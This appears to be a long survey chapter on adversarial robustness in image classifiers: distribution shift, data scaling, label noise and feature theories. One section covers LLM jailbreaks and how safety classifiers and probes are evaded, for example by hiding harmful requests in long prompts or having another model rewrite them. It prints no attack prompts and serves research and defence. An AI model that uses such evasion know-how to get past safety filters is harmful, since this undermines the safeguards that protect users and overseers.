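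The method perturbs both the network's inputs and its weights during training, while the ordinary networks in the comparison were trained without either perturbation. Perturbing weights is meant to improve generalisation, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from training on attacked inputs. Still, the result shows that a single training run can improve both resistance to attack and accuracy under a large natural shift.

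The adversarial training methods that resist attacks best are not always the ones that handle corruptions best. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared 15 of these methods on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions. With a ResNet-18, standard adversarial training scored 75.2% and their own method scored 77.8%. Their method repeatedly averages the weights of networks trained on clean images and on two kinds of attack. The method with the highest accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack, 48.3%, scored only 53.9% on the corrupted images. The comparison did not include an ordinarily trained network, so it cannot show whether any of these methods handles corruptions better than ordinary training.

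Adversarial training is most likely to help with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and when developers can retrain on data from the new environment. The bird recordings suggest that it can also help with changes in recording conditions. It tends to hurt in fog and at low contrast, and $\ell_2$ training also hurts when familiar backgrounds change. For $\ell_\infty$ training, the effect of new backgrounds probably depends on how large and how reliable the background cue was, which developers cannot yet measure. The right budget also depends on the purpose. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ budget that worked best against corruptions was an eighth of the one commonly used for defence, so a network tuned for a changing environment trains on much smaller perturbations than defenders usually plan for.

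## Does resistance to one attack hold against new attacks and in new settings?

An adversarially trained network has learned to resist one kind of attack on one kind of image. Once the network is in use, an attacker may alter images in a way the developers never tried, or attack photographs from a camera the developers never used. The usual test of a defence does not cover either case, because it repeats the training attack on images like those in the training set.

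### Defended networks on shifted images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 networks built to resist attacks. They took 187 of the networks from published work and trained the rest themselves. Most belonged to one of three groups, defined by the dataset and how much the attacker may change an image: CIFAR-10 with up to 8 steps per pixel value, CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.5, and ImageNet with up to 4 steps per pixel value.

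One set of tests applied the familiar type of attack to shifted images, using 15 corruptions and eight natural shifts (four for each data set). The other set used the original test images with six attacks that were new to most of the networks. The table shows the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Networks | Familiar attack, shifted images | New attacks, original images |
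|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 22 |

The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking classified 70.7% of the original images correctly under the familiar attack, but only 44.4% of the shifted images under the same attack and 35.8% of the original images under the new attacks. Without any attack, the shift reduced its accuracy from 93.2% to 76.0%, a drop of 17 percentage points, compared with 26 under the familiar attack.

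Fog and low contrast were among the worst shifts, reducing accuracy under attack by 30 and 32 points on average. Both also reduce the ordinary accuracy of many adversarially trained networks. Gaussian noise usually reduced accuracy under attack by only 9 points, but one published defence lost 46, a drop the benchmark does not fully explain. That defence ranked 22nd on the original images under the familiar attack and 57th when the ranking included the shifts and new attacks.

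### What a better score predicts

Despite these losses, networks that resisted the familiar attack better on the original images usually did so on shifted images too. For most shifts, a straight line fitted the results closely:

$$R_{\text{shifted}}\approx a\,R_{\text{original}}+b$$

A linear fit between networks' accuracy under attack on the original test and their accuracy under attack on shifted images explained more than 90% of the variation between networks. A developer can therefore use the original test to choose between defences, although the fit was weaker for noise, fog, low contrast and some natural shifts. Ordinary accuracy can't replace accuracy under attack for this purpose, because on CIFAR-10 it had no evident relation to accuracy under attack on shifted images.

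The slope $a$ is the share of an improvement in robustness that remains after the shift. For fog on ImageNet it was about 0.1, so ten more points of robustness on clear photographs would bring about one more point in fog. Li and colleagues also put a perfect score of 100 into the fitted lines to estimate how far existing methods could go. The predicted ceiling under dataset shift was 66% for the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ networks, 71% for the $\ell_2$ networks and 43% for ImageNet. These predictions extend the lines well beyond any network tested, and they apply only to existing methods, since a new kind of training could follow a different line.

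Methods designed for distribution shift did not raise the highest accuracy achieved on attacked, shifted images. One method that led a public ranking for corrupted images was 83.5% accurate on shifted CIFAR-10 images, but 0.5% accurate when the researchers attacked them. The version of adversarial training from Kireev and colleagues that perturbs a network's internal layers was 80.3% accurate on shifted images and 0.0% accurate under attack. Its developers had tuned it for corruptions, and the researchers attacked it with the much larger perturbation budget usual for testing defences. A method that combined training on several attacks with a technique for distribution shift was 26.2% accurate on attacked, shifted images, compared with 30.2% for standard adversarial training of a similar network.

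### Attacks of another kind

Robustness carries over fairly well between attacks that limit the size of the pixel changes. A network that resists changes of 8 steps usually also does well against changes of 12 steps, or against a limit in a different norm. Four of the six new attacks limit something else. One changes colours, another shifts parts of the image slightly, and two limit the change according to a learned measure of how similar two images look. Among the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ networks, robustness to the familiar attack predicted robustness to colour changes, but had practically no relation to robustness to image shifting or to one of the similarity attacks.

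This may be because a slight change of colour alters every pixel value a little, much as an $\ell_\infty$ attack does, while moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. That change far exceeds a budget of 8 steps, even though a person would hardly notice it.

Developers can train a network on these other attacks instead, but it may then lose resistance to the usual one. The table gives accuracies in per cent on the original CIFAR-10 images. The first network is a ResNet-18 and the others are larger ResNet-50s, so small differences mean little.

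| Attack used in training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8 steps | Average of the four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ changes | 83.4 | 49.4 | 19.1 |
| Colour changes | 93.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Image shifting | 86.2 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Learned similarity | 71.6 | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| Four types, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 25.0 |

The network trained on learned similarity looks like the best general defence, but two of the four attacks in the last column use the same kind of limit as its training attack. Li and colleagues themselves point out that an attack used to train a defence can't test how that defence copes with new attacks.

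A few training methods improved results against new attacks without using those attacks in training. One network scored 53.8% under the familiar attack, ranking 70th, but averaged 46.2% against the six new attacks, over ten points more than the network ranked first under the familiar attack. Anyone who expects an unfamiliar attack might reasonably prefer it, although its score against the most damaging of the six may be lower than that average.

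### Defences in unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that robustness generalises to unseen domains. A domain is a source or style of image, such as the photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that make up PACS. The researchers trained each network on several domains and tested it, without retraining, on one it had never seen. They used a budget of 2 steps per pixel value, and half of the training loss came from unattacked images. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the attack is AutoAttack.

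| Data set | Ordinary training: unseen domain, no attack | Adversarial training: unseen domain, no attack | Adversarial training: familiar domains, attacked | Adversarial training: unseen domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 93.6 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

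Ordinary networks scored between 0% and 0.3% under attack in the unseen domains, so some of the robustness from adversarial training clearly carried over. But on the first four data sets, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack fell by an average of about 25 points between the familiar domains and the unseen one, more than the 18-point average for CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ networks in OODRobustBench. The two studies differ more in their choice of comparison than in their numbers. Alhamoud and colleagues compare a defended network with an undefended one in the new domain, while Li and colleagues compare a defended network's score in the new domain with its score in the old one.

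The designs also differ in ways that should have helped the networks in the unseen domains. The networks had trained on several kinds of image rather than one, and the attacks had a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Robustness still almost vanished on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations. Accuracy there was already low without an attack.

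The hospital result is closer to a practical use. The networks learned to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and then classified images from another. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy at the new hospital by only about two points. The 61.0% accuracy under attack is modest for a task with only two possible answers. If half the images contain tumours, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and no attack can lower its score.

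A stronger form of adversarial training produced more robust networks than the first in every domain, familiar or unseen, which agrees with the linear trend. Both forms lowered ordinary accuracy in the unseen domains. The transfer gains that Salman and colleagues measured depended on retraining with data from the new task, and these networks had no such retraining.

Certificates from randomized smoothing also carried over to some extent. On PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain, but the drop for the new hospital was about four times as large. Visual difference between domains was a poor predictor of the drop in radius. Photographs were the domain least like the others by a standard measure, yet their average certified radius against sideways movement was slightly larger than that of the training domains.

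### Refusal training and unfamiliar requests

A language model produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Its developers first train it on a large, varied collection of text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get an answer that this safety training should prevent. It exploits an ability the model has, whereas an adversarial example for an image classifier causes a mistake in recognition. The same jailbreak often works for many requests.

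Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that many jailbreaks succeed because of *mismatched generalization*. The first stage of a model's training covers far more kinds of input than its safety training does. The model may therefore understand and follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Such a request is outside the distribution of the safety training but within the model's abilities. They also proposed a separate cause, *competing objectives*, in which a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe.

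Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests. They read the responses and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the topic, even if it was inaccurate. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unaltered requests and Claude answered none. When they tried 28 attacks on each request, at least one worked for every request on both models.

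The best evidence for the mismatch comes from comparing GPT-4 with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on requests written in one unfamiliar form. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow these requests, so 91% of its responses were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could follow them and gave harmful answers to 34%, because its greater ability extended to a form of request that its safety training did not cover.

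Claude's responses suggest that a learned defence can be narrow. One role-play attack succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Other attacks still worked on Claude. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it may have learned to recognise the format more than the harm.

The companies did not publish their training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their account a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the related prediction that attacks a model resists separately can succeed when combined.

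Researchers can run a more controlled test with languages, because they can choose which ones to include in safety training. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports attack success rates on multilingual sets of harmful requests after safety training in only the languages with the most available data. On one set, the rate was 1.16% for Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% for Qwen3-8B. On another, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%. Refusal evidently carries over between languages to a useful degree, but the extent depends on the model and the test. Translated requests also don't test resistance to attacks tailored to the model.

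### Classifiers that screen requests

Many developers add a separate classifier that checks requests before the main model answers them. Wei and colleagues argued that such safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker classifier may miss a harmful request that the main model can interpret. The classifier also has to detect harmful requests unlike those in its training data.

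*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared openly available classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

For some models, part of the gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. Young's totals imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, although its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of the public ones but only about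 a third of the new ones. The new prompts may have been harder as well as less familiar, since Young wrote them in styles expected to get past the classifiers.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes on whole data sets left out of training rather than on newly written prompts. Linear probes are simple classifiers that use the internal values a language model computes while processing a prompt. Fomin collected 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts from 18 sources, trained a probe on all but one source and tested it on the one left out. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when they did not. Across four language models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on left-out sources.

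One likely reason for the gap is a spurious feature, the source of each prompt. Several sources contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. Yet the gap remained on sources that contained both kinds of prompt, and seven standard remedies for distribution shift changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the information that best identified the source gave the worst result, which suggests that the probes also used some of that information to recognise harm. Fomin warns that even a probe with no gap might fail against someone trying to evade it.

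Ordinary use can also shift a classifier's inputs. Many systems add retrieved documents to a user's question for the model to consult. According to *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding such documents changed 3% to 24% of the decisions made by classifiers that screen requests, depending on the classifier, and most of the changes were for the worse.

Google DeepMind met a similar problem with prompt length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each classifier missed. The last classifier is a full language model instructed to judge the request, and it costs far more to run.

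| Harmful requests | Simple averaging probe | Attention probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Spread over a conversation | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by another model | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of words. The new probe scores short stretches of the prompt separately and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding text cannot dilute it. This worked even though the probe was not trained on very long prompts. Training an attention probe on such prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

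The redesign removed one cause of failure under shift but barely improved detection of requests that another language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. The new probe missed 42.5% of these, compared with 43.4% for the attention probe. The model rewrote each request once, without using the probe's responses, so an attacker who could adjust each attempt to the probe might evade it more often.

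## Do more data, cleaner data and larger models reduce adversarial vulnerability?

Collecting more examples, correcting existing ones, and training larger models for longer tend to improve accuracy on ordinary data, but their effect on accuracy under attack is less consistent. In one experiment, adding half a million photographs to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by about seven percentage points. A network trained on the same photographs without adversarial training scored zero under attack.

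### Why resisting attacks can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that much of their adversarially trained network's resistance to attacks did not extend to new images. The network, trained on CIFAR-10, classified its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was about 87%.

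To find out whether a shortage of examples could be the cause, they analysed a problem simple enough for exact results. An example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each class forms a Gaussian cloud:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt{d},\qquad \sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$$

The clouds are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. A typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size 1, and for large $d$ the noise in each coordinate is much larger. A classifier can determine the label from all the coordinates together, but not from any one alone.

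A simple way to learn the direction of $\theta$ is to multiply each example by its label, average the results and use the average $w$ as the weights of a linear classifier. If the constant $c$ is small enough, training on one example gives an error of at most 1%, because the signal adds up over the coordinates to about $d$ while most of the noise cancels.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can move this total by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, $w$ consists mostly of noise, so this sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d$. Noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary data, but it lets the attacker move the total by changing any coordinate. The attack succeeds once $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma$ exceeds 1. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so resisting the attack takes more than about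 $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, which grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no cleverer method avoids this growth. Apart from very small budgets, the number of examples needed lies in the range

$$C_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; C_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that they left unspecified. Below the lower limit, every learning method does practically no better under attack than guessing. Ordinary accuracy still takes only one example, whatever the dimension.

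Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give explicit constants for a version of this model. With an attack budget of 0.25 and 100 million coordinates, one example is enough to keep ordinary error to at most one third. Four examples are too few for any method to resist the attack, and 2,500 are enough to reduce the error under attack to 0.1%. With 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the lower limit on the number of examples needed to resist the attack falls below one, so it is uninformative. The theorem therefore shows that robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning and that this gap widens with dimension, but it cannot be used to predict how many photographs a real defence needs.

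The proof uses an unusually weak attacker, who adds the same perturbation to every example of a class and does not adapt it to the trained classifier. The lower limit therefore also applies to a distribution shift that happens to move each class in the worst direction. At least in this model, a shortage of examples causes failures under both adversarial attack and distribution shift.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every coordinate is $-1$ or $+1$, much like the nearly black and white pixels of MNIST digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attacks than to classify ordinary data. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $-1$ or $+1$ does not need the extra examples. The adversarially trained MNIST network appeared to do similar rounding.

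### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

Labels are expensive, but Carmon and colleagues reasoned that much of the extra data might not need them. A classifier resists an attack by giving the same answer for an image and its close neighbours, and a developer can train for that without knowing the right answer. The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images. They used it to label 500,000 more photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, then adversarially trained a new network on both sets. They proved that in the Gaussian model this procedure needs far fewer labels than learning from fully labelled data, and only a constant factor more examples.

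The missing labels made little difference. On photographs of house numbers, replacing the classifier's guesses with the true labels raised accuracy under attack by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones. The relevance of the unlabelled data matters more. If only half of the unlabelled examples in the Gaussian model belong to the task, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

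Later researchers used image generators, which can supply as many pictures as a developer has the computing power to train on. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used the most, with 300 million different images. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 when attackers may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The last figure comes from AutoAttack and the others from the strongest of several gradient attacks, so the older defences may look slightly better than they are.

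| Training | Extra images | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 96.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial, standard method | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, TRADES (penalises changes in the output) | None | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial, Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images | 93.7 | 73.7 |

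As the first row shows, extra photographs alone gave the ordinary network the best accuracy in the table on unattacked images but no resistance to attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach could go. They trained hundreds of combinations of network and data set and fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect generated images, one of these formulas becomes

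$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer images raise $E$ and change how much additional images help. When the images are good, developers should increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. The previous record holder had too many weights for the amount of data it saw. With the same computation, a network less than a third its size improved accuracy under attack from 70.7% to 71.6%.

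The fitted curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The best network had used a little over $10^{21}$, so this is nearly a billion times as much. The exact figures are not very reliable because the extrapolation is so large, but it is still a strong reason not to rely on scaling up existing methods.

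Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network misclassified. By the study's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the object named in the label, and some clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, they would average 90.5% on the whole set, close to the forecast ceiling. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5%. Three raters from the same team are a small sample, but the finding suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

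Progress has since been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published defences with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse, was 75.3% accurate under the same kind of attack. The comparison includes no CIFAR-10 defence published after 2024. On unattacked images, MeanSparse scores 93.6% and the best ordinary model scores 99.5%, so MeanSparse makes about 13 times as many mistakes. The ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 13 percentage points below the best ordinary one.

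### Unlimited examples without attacks

In the Gaussian model, averaging enough ordinary examples made the classifier resist attacks, without adversarial training. Neural networks trained on photographs do not become resistant this way. One possible reason is that even half a million photographs are too few.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on a task with practically unlimited data. A network had to decide whether a curve in a small grey image crossed itself. A program drew the curves at random and computed the correct label for each image, and the network trained on 66 million different images. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly, and its mistakes were mostly on curves where the crossing is hard to see.

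An attack that changed the pixels by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.15, which is very hard to notice, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It worked on both easy and hard curves. Nearly unlimited clean data had not removed the adversarial examples.

The researchers then restricted the attacker to the *data manifold*, the set of images that the drawing program can produce. This attack changed the numbers the program uses to draw a curve, and the researchers recomputed the correct label after each change. Even at the most damaging of nine attack sizes, accuracy was 94.8%, with over 90% fewer adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that people also find ambiguous.

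Clean training images all lie on the manifold, so they don't constrain the network's outputs just outside it, where the attacker's images lie. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images gave the network examples from this region and raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, far more than the attack's 0.15, so the attacked images now resembled ones the network had trained on.

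This is a much larger gain than noise training brings on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and Kindermans and Staats doubt that it would carry over. The noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% when the images were twice as wide and high and the attack was doubled to keep the change per pixel the same. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so larger attacks require more data to cover it. Photographs also have ambiguous labels, and nobody can define their manifold exactly.

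The Gaussian model escapes the problem because its noise already extends in every direction. Photographs vary in far fewer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. They then sampled the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class, by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was 90% confident. These inputs, most of which look like noise to a person, varied in about 3,060 dimensions. To measure this, the researchers used the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

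$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The result is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction.

Among 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack had regions with fewer dimensions. The most robust had about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs by the same measure. CLIP's regions filled most of the available dimensions despite its huge training set, and a meaningless string of letters produced a region as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

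Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a region this large comes close to every image, so a small change can always reach it. The measurements fit that explanation but do not test it independently, because the high dimension and the short distance are partly the same observation. If a short move from random noise is enough to reach a class, the resulting samples will still resemble noise and will vary in nearly every dimension.

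### Mislabelled examples

Correcting wrong labels is an obvious way to improve training data. A network that fits its training set perfectly misclassifies every mislabelled training image, and each of these images is then an adversarial example for any correctly classified image close to it.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out when this affects most of the data. Suppose the images form $K$ clusters of radius $\rho$, each equally common and each containing a single class, and that a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random. Once every cluster contains a mislabelled training image, every image in the data is within $2\rho$ of an error. This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the number of examples $m$ satisfies

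$$m\;\ge\;\frac{K}{\eta}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and a required probability of 95%, this gives about 76,000 examples. Collecting more data at the same error rate increases vulnerability here, because it adds mislabelled images and shortens the distance to the nearest one.

The theorem also covers classifiers that err only at the exact mislabelled images, where an attack would be unlikely to find the errors. Sanyal and colleagues therefore trained a network on 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some of the labels switched. At certain noise levels, the network's ordinary test error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. In its internal representation, attacked zeros that it misclassified as ones lay close to training zeros mislabelled as 1. The network learned the mislabelled copies late in training, so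 stopping early made it less vulnerable.

Adversarial training has a similar effect, because a network cannot easily fit a wrong label for one image and also classify all the nearby images correctly. The researchers assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed on 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network had evidently still memorised most of the wrong labels.

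Adversarial training also keeps networks from learning some correctly labelled examples. A rare kind of cat may look no more like other cats than a dog mislabelled as a cat does, and Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often failed to learn rare, correctly labelled images like this. This accounts for part of the networks' lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

More detailed labels also reduced vulnerability. A network that learned CIFAR-100's 100 narrow classes and then combined them into broad ones was harder to attack than a network that learned the broad classes directly. The researchers suggest that detailed labels help a network learn more meaningful features.

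Correcting labels is still a limited defence. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that human labellers' mistakes do less harm than random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues also state that removing wrong labels is not enough for robustness. The experiment with curves supports this, since a program generated the labels and the network was still easy to attack.

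### Fragile features in correct data

Even a perfectly labelled data set may teach a network to be vulnerable. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the right label but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

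$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature whose average agreement with the correct label is 0.3 is useful. If an attacker can always shift its value by 0.5 toward the wrong label, its average agreement falls to $-0.2$ and it becomes evidence for the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features that are useful without an attack, whether or not they remain useful under one, so a network learns both fragile and robust features.

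To test this, the researchers built a CIFAR-10 training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a target class for each image, made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to assign the image to that class, and then relabelled the image as the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". When the target was random, the visible content of the images was unrelated to the labels, so a new network trained on this set had little to learn from except the adversarial changes. It still classified unmodified test images well, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

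The opposite experiment removed the fragile features. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two images in the same way. The altered image contained mainly the features that this network used. A network trained normally on these images did well on the original test set, with and without attacks. When the researchers used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

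Better examples reduced vulnerability here without adversarial training of the final model. But the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to make the examples, so the resistance still came from training on attacks. The method also differs from the usual kind of data cleaning because the discarded features were correct and, unlike spurious features, also predict the label on fresh test data.

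Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on fragile features, so these features cannot explain every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later research found that they work in supervised learning but work poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when a network moves to a new task. They may be more useful for one way of learning a data set than for recognising objects in general.

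### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in how a network stores its features. A layer with $n$ units can represent only $n$ features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, where activating one feature makes others appear slightly active.

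On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the interference between them stays small, but an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively, and each has an activation of size 0.1. If the signs of the activations are random, the contributions mostly cancel and total about 0.05. If an attacker matches the sign of each activation to the sign of its overlap, the total is 0.5. Linear classifiers are vulnerable to chosen changes for the same reason.

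Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. They measured how well a second network could reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, which should be harder with more superposition. Reconstruction was better for adversarially trained versions. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network of this kind, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network harder to attack.

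The account is compatible with the experiment on seemingly mislabelled images, because features that interfere with each other can still be useful. It also suggests why defended networks benefit from being larger. If resisting attacks requires features to overlap less, a network of a given size can store fewer of them, and a larger network can make up for the loss.

### Larger models and the attacker's costs

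Without adversarial training, using more data and larger models seems to help mainly against changes that are not tailored to the model. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often changing a correctly classified image caused the model to misclassify it. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so each trend partly reflects the other.

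Data selection could compensate for quantity. The lowest rate, 10.3%, belonged to a version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as much web data came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues call all the changes attacks, but none used the models' gradients. They included geometric masks, added objects, standard corruptions, artistic renditions and similar changes. The results are therefore more relevant to robustness under distribution shift than to resistance to a determined attacker.

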